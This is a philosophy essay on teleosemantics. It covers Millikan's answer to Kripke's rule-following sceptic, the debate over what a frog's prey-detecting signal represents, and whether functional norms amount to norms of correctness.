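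A similar argument might work for addition. To add two long numbers, people add the digits in a column, carry if necessary, and move on to the next column. This procedure has been useful because each step works, no matter how many columns there are. Nobody has ever benefited from also checking whether the numbers had become too long and writing 5 if they had. If Jones dies halfway through an enormous sum, she has failed to finish adding, just as the wire that burned out failed to transmit the remaining pulses.

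Simon Blackburn made a similar suggestion without appealing to biology. He proposed that the right answer for an enormous sum is the one Jones would reach by repeating the procedures she is disposed to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that using a procedure is already following a rule, so Blackburn relies on what he set out to explain. Millikan can avoid this objection if she can identify the procedure by its biological function.

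Millikan still has to deal with a more modest rival to addition, a rule that requires people to add the numbers they can take in and does not apply to any others. Jones would not violate this rule by adding larger numbers, and it contains no strange instruction to write 5. It also fits every past success. The hoverfly case is less troubling, because a female *could* have passed at 505° per second, whereas no human could take in an inaccessible number. To exclude the restricted rule, Millikan has to say that a general explanation is better than one that stops at the limits of human ability. Physicists reason this way when they do not restrict a law to the masses that happen to exist. But the argument then depends entirely on an objective difference between the general rule and the restricted one, and history does not provide that difference.

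### Whether functions can be natural

Boghossian doubts that naturalness extends to mathematics. He finds it plausible that some properties are more natural than others, because they make things objectively similar or figure in laws. He finds it less plausible that there are natural functions, and sees no obvious notion of naturalness that would cover both. A philosopher could define "natural" as whatever makes "+" stand for addition, but this would not explain what makes it do so.

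A defender might reply that laws of nature already involve mathematical functions. When two bodies combine, their electric charges add, and a law on which they quadded would need an exception. If there is an objective difference between laws and gerrymandered regularities, addition may get its privileged status from its place in the laws. Millikan's own hoverfly rule needs something like this, because it includes a subtraction that the sceptic could replace with a function that behaves differently above a certain angular velocity. So anyone who accepts her answer to the quoverfly has already accepted that some functions are objectively simpler than others.

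The reply does not fully answer Boghossian. Most of the functions that mathematicians study appear in no law, and the charges in the universe may never add up to an inaccessible number. Boghossian admits that the subject needs a longer discussion. But his doubt is a more serious problem for Millikan than his remark about evolution, because she can accept that selection is not sensitive to enormous numbers, while her account needs a preference for addition over quus-like functions.

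Boghossian does not think the difficulty is peculiar to arithmetic. He points out that "dog" applies to every dog, actual or possible, and to nothing else. A theory of meaning therefore has to explain why the word would apply to dogs that nobody will ever meet. He leaves open whether empirical words are indeterminate in the same way. They may be easier for Millikan to explain, since dogs have affected people and their ancestors, while numbers have not.

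### Thoughts that never helped anyone to survive

People think about operas, quarks and prime numbers, but thoughts about quarks probably never helped anyone reproduce. If a thought could have a content only because earlier thoughts with that content had been useful, people could not think about most of science and culture.

Millikan does not need every content to have such a history. The rat that avoids soap conforms to a useful general rule, even if avoiding soap has never helped a rat. Similarly, the general human capacity to form concepts must have been useful, but the individual concepts it produces need not have been. A concept of a quark could even be harmful, as the rat's avoidance of corn can be, and still keep its content.

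Contents that go beyond anything that could affect the thinker raise a harder problem. Suppose Jones believes that all copper conducts electricity. Her plans will succeed as long as the copper she deals with conducts electricity, so why is her belief also about copper in distant galaxies? The natural reply is that she uses the concepts *all* and *copper* in many other thoughts, and that the same general way of combining them explains why those thoughts have been useful. This reply repeats the argument about long sums, and it too depends on preferring the more general explanation.

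### What the psychologists would have to find

The step from the rat to Jones is the least complete part of the argument. Millikan can state the rule the rat inherited, and anyone can work out from it what follows when the rat eats soap and becomes ill. But she cannot state the corresponding rule for a child learning arithmetic, which would have to yield the purpose of adding from a finite number of examples that also fit quaddition.

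Millikan argues that some such rule exists, since otherwise human intentions would be biological accidents. But this argument is not enough, because concept formation may well have a function that isn't specific enough to give every concept a determinate content. Selection might have favoured a mechanism that produces useful habits with symbols, and those habits could be equally useful whichever quus-like function they fitted.

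In *Wittgenstein and the Possibility of Meaning* (2024), Alexander Miller agrees that human nature is important. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that general facts about human beings all but guarantee that training in arithmetic will succeed. But he thinks the fact that Jones's intention concerns addition is primitive, with no explanation in more basic terms. Millikan hopes to explain this fact by the functions of the mechanisms that make the training succeed. For this she needs a mechanism whose function is to find the general pattern in a set of examples. If its function were only to reproduce the answers teachers reward, Jones's purpose would not extend to sums that no teacher ever sets.

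## Whether selection fixes one content or several

A frog will snap at a pellet from a toy gun if the pellet is small and dark and moves at a suitable speed. Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what the signal in its brain represents. The frog is mistaken if the signal means that there is food ahead, but not if it means only that something small and dark is moving there. Both contents seem to fit the history of selection. This is a case of *functional indeterminacy*, in which selection history fits several function ascriptions that imply different contents. If teleosemanticists can't explain what such a simple signal represents, they may also be unable to explain what words and beliefs represent.

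### What frogs and toads respond to

The frog example that philosophers use comes from work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded the activity of single fibres in frogs' optic nerves. They kept each frog still on a cork platform and put a grey metal hemisphere, 14 inches across, in front of its eye. Small magnets held objects against the inside of the hemisphere, and the experimenters moved the objects with a larger magnet on the outside. Earlier physiologists had tested frogs' eyes with small spots of light. Lettvin's team wanted to show the frog a wider range of things, including some it would eat and some it would flee.

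The experimenters found four main kinds of fibre, which responded to sharp edges, to small dark objects with curved outlines, to moving edges and to dimming. The debate about content concerns the second kind, which they called *convexity detectors*. These fibres responded to objects up to 3° across (about six times the width of the full moon). They did not respond to the straight edge of a larger dark square, but they did if the square came in corner first. When the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, the fibres did not respond. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and the two moved together.

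Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They also described each kind of fibre by the feature that excited it most, which for these was the curved edge of a dark object. The 1959 paper therefore contains both descriptions that philosophers later argued over. The frogs could not move, so the recordings do not show which fibres make a frog snap. The paper includes only general observations about behaviour, such as that a frog will starve among food that doesn't move, and that a bit of dangled meat will fool it.

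Jörg-Peter Ewert began to study behaviour and brain together in the early 1960s, using common toads. His *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes how he moved black shapes in a circle around a toad, against a white background, and counted how often the toad turned towards them. Toads treated a stripe as prey when it moved lengthwise (a "worm") but not when the same stripe moved at right angles to its length (an "antiworm"). Valdez and Nishikawa (1997), who studied feeding in frogs, summarise his finding in the same way. Young toads show the preference after metamorphosis even if they have never caught anything, so they do not need to learn it.

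Ewert's group also recorded from certain midbrain cells in freely moving toads. When a worm-like stripe crossed the part of the scene a cell was sensitive to, the cell fired faster and faster, and the toad turned towards the stripe shortly after the firing peaked. An antiworm produced one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. When the researchers destroyed a neighbouring region that normally inhibits these cells, both the cells and the toads stopped distinguishing worms from antiworms. Electrically stimulating the layer containing the cells made toads try to catch prey that wasn't there. These results are much better evidence than the 1959 recordings that a particular brain state controls prey-catching.

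Ewert's experiments show in detail what causes a toad's response, but they don't settle what the toad's signal represents. A toad snaps at the front end of a black stripe on a white background, but at the back end of a white stripe on a black background, so it usually misses the white stripe. Ewert observes that one can evaluate this in different ways. It fails as a method of feeding, but in both cases the toad aims at a place where the light has just dimmed. The signal about the white stripe is therefore wrong if it represents where the prey is, but right if it represents where the light has dimmed.

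### Fodor's argument

By 1990 Jerry Fodor had abandoned his own functional theory of content, and he used the frog against everyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he assumed, unrealistically and for the sake of argument, that flies and small dark moving things always go together. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. According to teleosemantics, the content of the frog's signal depends on what selection favoured its detector for detecting.
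2. Where frogs evolved, all flies were small dark moving things, and all small dark moving things were flies.
3. A frog that snapped at flies therefore snapped on the same occasions as a frog that snapped at small dark moving things, and ate just as well.
4. So selection for detecting flies was equally selection for detecting small dark moving things.
5. We can therefore describe the detector's function in either way.
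6. On one description a snap at a pellet involves an error, and on the other it does not.
7. The history of selection therefore does not settle whether the frog is in error.

If a representation's content depends on which description someone prefers, the theory no longer explains content in naturalistic terms.

The step from 3 to 4 is the doubtful one. Two habits can be equally good for frogs in a certain environment even though only one of the properties involved explains why they are good.

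### Selection of and selection for

The argument leaves out a distinction that Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, drew in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). His example was a child's toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through smaller and smaller holes. The smallest balls happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small ones, because size gets them through the holes and colour makes no difference.

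Eating flies kept frogs alive because flies are nutritious. If most of the dark specks in the pond had been pellets, a frog that caught them would have starved. So even if every dark speck was a fly, the darkness of flies does not explain why eating them kept frogs alive.

Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, accepts the distinction but argues that natural selection cannot draw it. He contrasts natural selection with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have elaborate roots, but she selects only for price, because that is what she has in mind. Her purpose also settles what she would do if the best-selling zinnias had short roots. Natural selection has nothing in mind, so in Fodor's view it can't favour one of two properties that always occur together. Laws of nature might distinguish the properties instead, but Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini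 argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that there are no suitable laws of selection, because whether a trait is useful depends on too much else about the creature and its surroundings.

This would be a problem for much of biology as well as for teleosemantics. But the toy has no mind either, and it still selects for size. To explain why the small balls reached the bottom, we only need to know what determined whether a ball fell through. The frog's case doesn't require a general law about which traits are useful, either. The chemistry of digestion explains why an insect nourishes a frog and a pellet doesn't, so it supports the claim about what would have happened in a pond full of pellets.

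Fodor also charges teleosemantics with circularity. He writes that "selected for" is itself intentional, and that intentionality can't explain itself. Here he seems to confuse two words that he carefully distinguishes at the start of his paper. A phrase is *intensional*, with an "s", if replacing one description of a thing with another can turn a truth into a falsehood. A state is *intentional*, with a "t", if it is about something, as a belief is. "Selected for" is intensional, but so is "because". A bridge may collapse because a lorry weighs forty tonnes and not because it is the only red lorry in town, even if the same lorry fits both descriptions, and the collapse doesn't depend on anyone's thoughts. Teleosemantics would be circular only if selection depended on intentional states, and Fodor's examples do not establish that it does.

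He makes a better point in a footnote. If selection history constitutes a state's content, we can't also discover that selection favoured the state for having that content. A teleosemanticist should agree. On such a theory, selection favoured frogs whose signals occurred when there was food to catch, and for a signal to have a certain content is for it to have that kind of history. So the theorist can't explain the signal's evolution by citing its meaning as a further cause.

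The appeal to causes therefore answers the argument from properties that always occur together. But it excludes only properties that made no difference to the frogs' success. The darkness of flies did make a difference, because frogs could eat flies only because something about how flies looked made the frogs snap.

### Chains of selected effects

Karen Neander illustrated this remaining problem with a herd of antelope. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the example, a change in the shape of the antelopes' haemoglobin lets them absorb more oxygen, so they can move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. They eat better, resist disease, outrun predators, attract mates and leave more offspring. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of these effects, so all of them seem to be its function.

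The frog's detector had a similar chain of effects. Its response to small dark moving things helped the frog catch them, which fed the frog and so helped it reproduce. The problem does not depend on every dark speck being a fly. Even if half the specks in the pond had been bits of dirt, each step would still have contributed to the detector's survival.

Papineau tries to pick out one step by looking for a *specific function*, such as the heart's function of pumping. He thinks frogs probably have no desires whose objects could settle what the signal is about, because separate channels of visual information guide a frog's prey-catching, its avoidance of obstacles and its escape from looming threats, and brain damage can remove one ability and leave the others. He therefore looks for the specific function of the prey-catching system itself. If a frog catches an insect but fails to swallow it,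 the fault may lie in the swallowing mechanism, and if it swallows the insect but fails to digest it, the fault may lie in the stomach. The specific function of the prey-catching system is just to catch flying insects.

For some years Papineau thought that this still left the content open, because the signal might belong equally to a larger system that catches and swallows prey. He now argues that the content is not left open, because we can explain how the larger system works by dividing it into a part that catches and a part that swallows, without mentioning the signal. We need the signal only to explain how the catching part works.

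This is a good reason for leaving digestion and reproduction out of the content. It less clearly favours insects over small dark things, since one flick of the tongue catches both. Papineau answers that a frog gains nothing by catching a speck of dirt, but it gains nothing by catching a poisonous insect either. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, points out that the frog has no other system for ensuring its insects are safe to eat, so it is unclear why the specific function is to catch flying insects rather than *non-poisonous* flying insects.

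### Near causes and distant ones

A frog detects an insect only through the light that reaches its eye, so one might also ask why the signal doesn't represent the light or the retinal image. Dretske raised this problem with his magnetic bacteria. Millikan answers that light and retinal images do not feed frogs. Neander treats the light as a mere means, as she does with the red tomato, but several critics doubt that this fits with the rest of her theory.

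An experiment by Ewert's group gives some independent support to the more distant content. The group moved squares around freely moving toads at various distances. Retinal cells responded to the angle a square took up in the toad's view, but the midbrain cells responded to its actual size. A small square nearby and a large square further off can produce retinal images of the same size, so the midbrain signal does not correspond to any one size of image. A critic could still say that the signal represents a long list of combinations, each of an image and some cue to distance. Dretske worried about this same move, and these recordings do not rule it out.

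### Contents that grow too specific

Theories that look to the success of the frog's behaviour face the opposite danger, of giving its signal too much content. An infected fly might make the frog ill, and a nearby crow might eat the frog while it was busy with the fly. So on the occasions that contributed to selection, there was uninfected food and no crow. Neander argued that on Millikan's theory the frog's signal should represent all of this. She made the same objection about the male hoverfly, whose chases led to descendants only if the female was fertile, lived long enough to lay eggs and had viable offspring. A male that chases an infertile female, or a female that a bat is about to eat, would then misrepresent her.

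Oxygen and gravity also had to be present, but a theorist can exclude them, like the weather in the bee example, because they aren't specific to the signal. The same argument doesn't exclude the absence of crows, because frogs don't need it in the same way when they aren't hunting.

Millikan replies that the frog's signal could have such a specific content only if its visual system had the function of producing signals that matched those conditions. For that, the system would have to be sensitive to something that carried information about infections and crows, and she thinks it isn't. The philosopher Manolo Martínez disagrees. According to Bergman, he argues that animals can generally detect these very specific conditions in the sense that Millikan needs. One reason to think so is that, if most flies are healthy, a small dark moving thing is good evidence of a healthy fly, much as it is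 good evidence of food. If Millikan says that the frog can detect food, even though it can't see that something is food, she has to explain why it can't detect healthy food by the same means.

### Six answers about the frog

Neander ordered the possible contents from means to ends. The frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. She called contents near the start of this series *low* and those near the end *high*. Martínez observed that a low content makes the signal more reliable, while a high content makes a true signal more valuable. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a frog's detector fires 100 times, that 95 of these are responses to small dark moving things, and that 70 of those things are edible. If the signal has the low content, it is true 95 times, but there is something to eat on only 70 of those occasions, or about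 74 per cent. If it has the high content, it is true only 70 times, but there is something to eat every time it is true.

Besides those of Millikan, Neander and Papineau, the literature often discusses three other proposals. Nicholas Agar combines high and low contents, while Martínez appeals to natural kinds. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that the existing accounts all fail and offers his own, "explanation-based teleosemantics". The table applies each proposal to a pellet and to a small, dark, edible piece of dangled meat.

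| Philosopher | What the signal represents | Snap at a pellet | Snap at the meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | error | correct |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | correct | correct |
| Papineau | a flying insect | error | error |
| Agar | small, dark, moving frog food | error | correct |
| Martínez | something like a fly, as a natural kind | error | error |
| Artiga | something like a fly | error | error |

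(The entry for Millikan fits what she wrote in 1991. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, notes that she takes a different line in a paper of 2023.)

Millikan holds that the frog's signal represents food because the prey-catching system uses the signal to get food, and normally succeeds only if food is there. Her main difficulty is the infected fly. She must also accept that healthy frogs in ordinary ponds are often wrong, which follows from her view that healthy devices can fail.

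Neander's reason is that a visual system can't have been selected for a sensitivity it never had. Frogs' eyes don't respond to nutritional value, so on her view their visual signals don't represent it. She adds that vision scientists explain how animals recognise things by starting with the things' visible features, and that a theory of content should fit those explanations. Her main difficulty is to rule out even lower-level contents, such as the image on the retina. Papineau thinks her view also wrongly assumes that an unhelpful environment alone cannot make a healthy animal's signal false. A healthy sperm that meets no ovum fails to do what it is for, so it is hard to see why a healthy frog's signal could not fail in a similar way.

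Papineau's proposal depends on the specific function of the prey-catching system, and its main difficulty is the poisonous insect. Agar includes in the content every property that helped cause the detector's selection. This avoids an arbitrary choice between darkness and nourishment, but freedom from infection presumably also helped cause the selection, so the content may again grow without limit.

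Martínez asks why being small, dark, mobile and nutritious went together so often in the frog's pond. The reason is that the pond had flies, and the way flies develop and reproduce keeps those properties together. Philosophers call such a kind a *homeostatic property cluster*. Martínez concludes that the signal represents the kind that explains the cluster. This fits an animal that eats one sort of thing, but Ewert's list of what fits a toad's category of prey includes beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes, which don't belong to any natural kind that leaves out most other small animals. Artiga combines Martínez's approach with Millikan's and extends it to representations that don't stand for natural kinds, which may help with the toad. His approach still needs an explanation that stops at the right place in the chain, and the infected fly shows how hard it is to find one.

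### The kimu

In 1992, Paul Pietroski invented a case to show how strange the high contents can be. The kimu are colour-blind creatures whose only predators, the snorf, hunt in a valley at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state, B, that red things cause. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this climb takes them away from the snorf.

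On Millikan's theory, B represents a place without snorf, because the absence of snorf is what made climbing the hill useful. Pietroski thinks B obviously represents red. The kimu may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one if they did. If somebody planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly go towards it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan accepts that B represents something like "fewer snorf this way", and she distinguishes the properties a state represents from the properties that cause it. She asks how else a tortoise could think that there is chow in a certain direction, when nothing looks nutritious as such. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. Price's defence seems weaker than Millikan's, since many people climb hills to see the sunrise.

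Papineau thinks Pietroski's readers add to the story by imagining kimu with a general sense of sight, which could also help them find apples or avoid blood. If B had many uses like these, its content would be whatever condition made all of them succeed, and that might well be red. If B only ever sends kimu uphill away from danger, saying that B represents safety is less odd. The red flag then causes a fatal error, much as the pellet causes a harmless one. Papineau's reply is the most persuasive because it explains why the case seems so clear to Pietroski and why the content would change if the kimu were more like us.

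### Accepting more than one content

Bergman proposes that the frog's signal has no single correct content. Philosophers disagree about what a good theory should imply about the frog. Some want the content to make sense of the frog's behaviour, which favours food. Others want it to reflect what the frog can tell apart, which favours small dark moving things. Bergman thinks the best explanation of this disagreement is that the signal has several contents. On this view, selection history gives the signal several real standards to meet, so a snap at a pellet meets one and fails another.

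He does not think this makes the signal useless. Suppose an English sentence were indeterminate between "There is a fly over there" and "There is a small dark moving thing over there". A talking frog that heard it would still know where to aim its tongue.

A theorist who accepts this has to explain why human beliefs are not equally indeterminate. Bergman's explanation is that people form a belief on many kinds of evidence and use it for many purposes. He imagines a frog that learns to ignore pellets from a toy gun when it hears the pop that precedes them. If the frog's signal meant only that something small and dark was moving, it would fail to produce a true signal each time it ignored a pellet, and learning would have made it worse at representing things. It is more natural to say that the signal was about flies, or edible things, all along, and that the frog has become better at spotting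 them. (He credits Peter Schulte with a possible reply, that the content might simply change as the frog learns.) Variety of use excludes contents at the other end of the series. The belief about the umbrella in the closet, for example, can serve many plans, so its content can't be the condition for the success of just one of them.

The argument is plausible, though Bergman himself calls it "somewhat impressionistic". It also fits Papineau's answer about the kimu. On both views, a state's content becomes more definite as the animal uses the state in more ways, so the frog would be a poor guide to human thought because it does so little with what it sees.

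### Vagueness or quus

In 2021 Bergman compared the frog's signal with a vague word such as "bald". Calling a man with a full head of hair bald would be wrong, even though baldness doesn't begin at an exact number of hairs. The frog's signal also has a limited range of possible contents, which excludes helicopters. Kripke's sceptic, by contrast, puts no limit on what a word might mean.

By 2024 Bergman had mostly given up the comparison with vagueness. On his account of the frog, a possible content is either on the list or off it. If "tall" had such a list, with contents such as *at least 179.9 cm* and *at least 180.0 cm*, there would have to be a sharp line between heights on the list and heights off it, and there seems to be no such line. Vagueness probably needs a different explanation, and Bergman finds one in Millikan, who thinks that a word like "tall" has been useful for things at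 no fixed distance from a central case. A closer comparison for the frog may be the word "book", which can stand for a physical object or for the text in it. People seldom need to decide which they mean, but sometimes the choice affects whether what they say is true.

This does not yet help the sceptic, but Bergman sees that the sceptic has another argument. All past successes happened before some future date, so they also fit the hypothesis that the signal means *an insect before that date or a pellet after it*. To make this hypothesis fit an explanation of success, he imagines a researcher who rewards any frog that catches a pellet after that date. He takes a related problem from Martínez, about a speck that moves too fast for any frog to catch. The frog's signal seems to represent the speck's position, but no frog has succeeded, or could succeed, by acting on such a signal. Several mapping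 rules therefore give the same results for all slower specks but different results for this one, just as plus and quus give the same results for small numbers.

Bergman answers the pellet case with the same assumption about natural properties that Millikan already needed against the quoverfly. He is also optimistic about cases like the fast speck but leaves the argument for another occasion.

Having several contents may not harm a frog, but it would matter a good deal in arithmetic. When Jones learned to add, she pleased her teachers by giving the sums. Giving the sum and pleasing the teacher are two steps in one chain, like catching an insect and digesting it, and they imply different standards for sums that no teacher will ever set. Jones's other uses of addition help to separate the two standards, because when she splits a bill or measures a floor, she needs the sum whether or not a teacher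 would reward it. But these uses don't exclude quus-like functions, which give the same results as addition for every bill and floor. To exclude them, Millikan still has to assume that addition is the more natural way to go on.

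## Whether a functional norm is a norm of correctness

If content comes from functions, teleosemanticists have to explain how failing to perform a function could amount to being wrong, as Smith is when she answers 28. Kripke doubted that any description of what people do could explain this. He wanted whatever makes Jones mean addition to contain directions for what she *should* answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that the relation of meaning to future action "is normative, not descriptive".

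### Norms that prescribe nothing

Norms can be prescriptive or descriptive. A *prescriptive* norm implies, without any further premise, that somebody ought to do something. A *descriptive* norm is only a standard that things can meet or miss. Average rainfall is a descriptive norm, and a year's rainfall can fall below it without anyone having done anything wrong.

Teleosemanticists usually reply to Kripke that functional norms are descriptive. A damaged pineal gland fails to do what pineal glands were selected for, and biologists can say so without using an "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemanticists take the same view of the norms of content. Since they don't think that truth and falsity involve an "ought", they are not trying to derive an "ought" from an "is", which Hume warned against.

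Papineau and Tanney (1999), in *Normativity and Judgement*, debate whether this leaves out what is normative about thought. Papineau remarks that natural selection may have designed his knuckles for hitting people, but it doesn't follow that he ought to hit anyone. Likewise, he thinks selection designed beliefs to track the truth but denies that this shows people ought to believe what is true. Millikan, by contrast, describes her theory as providing norms. Papineau classes her account of content with his own but thinks she is mistaken about the norms.

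### Whether "correct" implies "ought"

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), discuss what they call the "simple argument" for prescriptions about meaning:

1. If "green" means green, then it is correct for a speaker to apply it to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
2. Therefore, if "green" means green, a speaker ought to apply it to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

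Nearly everyone accepts the premise. The conclusion needs some revision, since nobody can apply "green" to every green thing. Daniel Whiting suggests that a speaker *may* apply the word to a thing if and only if it is green. But many philosophers deny that even this follows, because "correct" may only distinguish true uses of a word from false ones. Suppose Jones calls a red thing green, and neither she nor her audience cares whether that is true. She has said something false, but it isn't obvious that she has broken a rule. Whiting answers that she has, though not a very serious one.

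Some defenders of the argument borrow a distinction from Gideon Rosen. Calling a performance of the Moonlight Sonata correct says more than that the pianist played the right notes. It adds that the performance has the feature that makes performances of the piece correct. Calling a use of "green" correct may likewise say more than that it is true. Glüer and Wikforss reply that both notions sort uses of the word in the same way, so defenders have to show that a theory of meaning needs the richer one.

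The simple dispositional theory fails because it makes Smith's answer of 28 correct. This objection from error holds even if nobody has any obligation to add properly. If meaning requires only correctness conditions, a teleosemanticist has to explain how an answer can be false, but does not have to explain why anyone should care whether it is.

### The value of truth

Papineau derives the "oughts" about belief from the value people place on truth. Someone who wants a fast car ought to tune it well, and someone who wants true beliefs ought to use methods that tend to produce them. Truth can also matter morally, as with beliefs about the dangers of smoking. Where there is no such reason to want the truth, Papineau thinks there is no "ought" either. He imagines an elderly man who avoids evidence about his chances of developing cancer because it would upset him. If the man can do nothing about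 cancer, his hopeful belief will probably not affect his actions. Papineau doesn't see what the man has done wrong, even if the belief is false.

Tanney replies that this misidentifies the source of the norm. Suppose a woman wants true beliefs and so stops visiting her astrologer. Her desire explains this only if she has come to believe that astrology is unreliable, and that belief must already aim at the truth, whatever she wants. For Tanney, truth is a standard that comes with the practice of giving and asking for reasons. People can fall short of it and still take part in the practice, just as an error in baseball is still a move in the game. She thinks that science, conceived as a search for laws, does not allow for errors of this kind.

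Teleosemantics seems to have room for error, since Neil's mistaken thought about the currawong is still a thought about magpies. Tanney has a stronger point when she argues that a full participant in the practice can justify what she thinks, whereas animals and small children may respond to the norms of rationality but are not responsible to them. This is close to Fowke's complaint that Millikan has not explained how Jones knows what she means.

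Papineau allows that assertion depends on a rule, roughly that one should say only what is true. But he thinks speakers need only *accept* the rule, as people may accept a rule against splitting infinitives. Accepting a rule is a psychological attitude, so a naturalist who can explain attitudes can explain this one too.

### True, healthy and useful

A teleosemanticist still has to explain why a false belief is *false* and not merely defective. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, gives an example of misrepresentation without any defect. Because of an optical illusion, she sees ten steps outside her house when there are twelve, and she falls, although her eyes and brain have worked as they should. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, describe the reverse case, in which a producer misfires and the resulting signal happens to match the world. The signal is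 true, and if the consumer succeeds by acting on it, the success is an accident.

Truth and usefulness also don't always go together. A false belief can do people good, as when they overestimate their social standing and become more enterprising. Papineau illustrates how a true belief can be worthless by imagining a man who spends a month counting the blades of grass in his garden and ends up knowing something of no interest to anyone.

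So on Millikan's theory a belief is false when the condition its mapping rule assigns to it does not hold, as when a hoverfly takes a pebble for a female. "False" therefore means neither "broken" nor "harmful". A heart pumps blood without standing for anything to a consumer, so no mapping rule applies to it, and it can be defective but not false. This is a good answer if truth requires only that a representation match the condition its mapping rule assigns to it.

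### Haugeland's birds

John Haugeland argued in "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) that getting things right requires more than functioning properly as a carrier of information. He imagines insect-eating birds that live where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are not. The birds have evolved a mechanism that detects yellow butterflies and stops the birds from eating them. Because of a limitation in its design, an unusual pattern of red and green stripes also sets it off, although butterflies with that pattern are generally edible.

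Haugeland thinks biology gives no grounds for saying that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow. Every healthy bird of the species rejects the striped butterflies, and biological norms only let us compare an individual with what is normal for its species. Nothing makes it the mechanism's function to detect yellow rather than *yellow or striped red and green*. Haugeland concludes, in a passage that Toribio quotes, that the birds' response can mean only "whatever actually elicits it in normal birds in normal conditions".

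This is the disjunction problem for a whole species. It defeats any theory that determines content from the responses of healthy animals, which Millikan's does not. Avoiding butterflies helped earlier birds only when the butterflies were poisonous, so on her theory the response represents poison, and every bird that rejects an edible striped butterfly is mistaken. Haugeland described a slightly different error, which was about colour. Neander's theory may allow for it, because selection presumably favoured the mechanism for responding to yellow and not for responding to stripes, which only deprived the birds of food.

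Haugeland also explained what he thought the birds lack. As Mann and Pain describe his view, people who represent objects are committed to the objects' behaving consistently, and they have several ways to check. They can find out a butterfly's colour by looking, by using a colorimeter, or by analysing its cells chemically, and if the results conflict, they know something has gone wrong. Mann and Pain reply that this commitment might itself consist in proper functions, including those that come from learning and culture. Haugeland did not argue that it couldn't, but Mann and Pain don't show how it would work, so they have only kept the possibility open.

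### Mistakes that deserve blame

Toribio agrees with Haugeland that biology leaves something out, but they disagree about what. Her fall on the steps shows that a healthy system can get things wrong, and she thinks teleological theories can explain this kind of error. She calls it *mindless misrepresentation* and compares it to a legal case from Sudan. A man named Ngok Keir heard noises outside his house, threw his fish spear at what he took to be a marauding monkey, and killed a woman who was cutting grain. He was sane and had made a terrible mistake, but the court did not hold him responsible for it and found him not guilty.

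According to Toribio, biology can't explain *cognitive error*, a mistake that the thinker should have avoided. For example, a trained logician knows that London is larger than Paris, learns that Paris is larger than St Louis, and then asserts that St Louis is larger than London. People can ask him for his reasons and show him where they fail. His assertion would be false even if he never had anything to do with these cities, so its falsity doesn't seem to consist in failure at a practical task. But Toribio argues that teleological theories always define right and wrong by success or failure in such tasks.

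This argument confuses blame with falsity. The logician deserves blame for how he reached his conclusion, but he might have made the same false assertion blamelessly if a reliable atlas had misprinted the populations. A theory of content can therefore explain falsity without explaining blame. The point about practical tasks is harder to answer. Millikan can say that the logician's belief has a derived function even if he never acts on it, but she then depends on the same unfinished account of concept formation as in the case of "+". Hlobil's *Teleo-Inferentialism* proposes a compromise in which the norms that govern inferences fix the contents of thoughts, and the proper working of people's innate capacities explains those norms. Success in practical tasks would then not have to fix the content of each sophisticated thought directly.

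### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept much of the biology but deny that it yields content. They agree that selection has given animals inner states that respond reliably to features of the world and guide what the animals do. But they argue that a state can guide a response without representing that "things stand thus and so". They call the difficulty of explaining content in naturalistic terms the *hard problem of content*. They conclude that the simplest minds have no content, and that content depends on social practices.

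Mann and Pain find two separate criteria in this objection. Under the *truth-evaluable criterion*, a state with content must be capable of being true or false. Under the *intensionality criterion*, it must represent its object in a particular way, or under a particular description.

They agree that teleosemantics must meet the truth-evaluable criterion and argue that Millikan's version does. Hutto and Myin assume that teleosemanticists build content by adding functions to correlations. The number of rings in a tree correlates with its age, but it is hard to see how giving the rings the function of correlating with age would make them true or false. Dretske and Neander may be open to this objection, although Neander defended her approach at length. Millikan's mapping rules depend on what the consumer needs in order to succeed, so they are not correlations. If a shadow makes a frog snap, the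 signal is false because the world isn't as the signal requires, and this falsity explains why the frog catches nothing.

Hutto and Myin could accept this whole account of the frog and still refuse to call the signal false. They call the way simple minds target things "Ur-intentionality", and they agree that it involves functional norms. Mann and Pain therefore worry that this part of the dispute is merely verbal. The worry seems fair unless critics can say what else truth conditions involve. Michael Rescorla made a similar objection and put the burden of proof on teleosemanticists, but Millikan complained that he never said what truth conditions are.

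The intensionality criterion does at least specify something further. Suppose Fred reads in the morning paper that Mark Twain has died and is mildly interested. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a much-loved neighbour, has died, and he is upset. Fred doesn't know that they are the same man. Followers of Gottlob Frege say that his two beliefs have different contents because they present the man in different ways. Hutto and Myin argue that selection can't explain such differences, since an explanation by selection holds however one describes the thing it mentions. (That premise is doubtful, because "selected for" works like "because" in this respect.)

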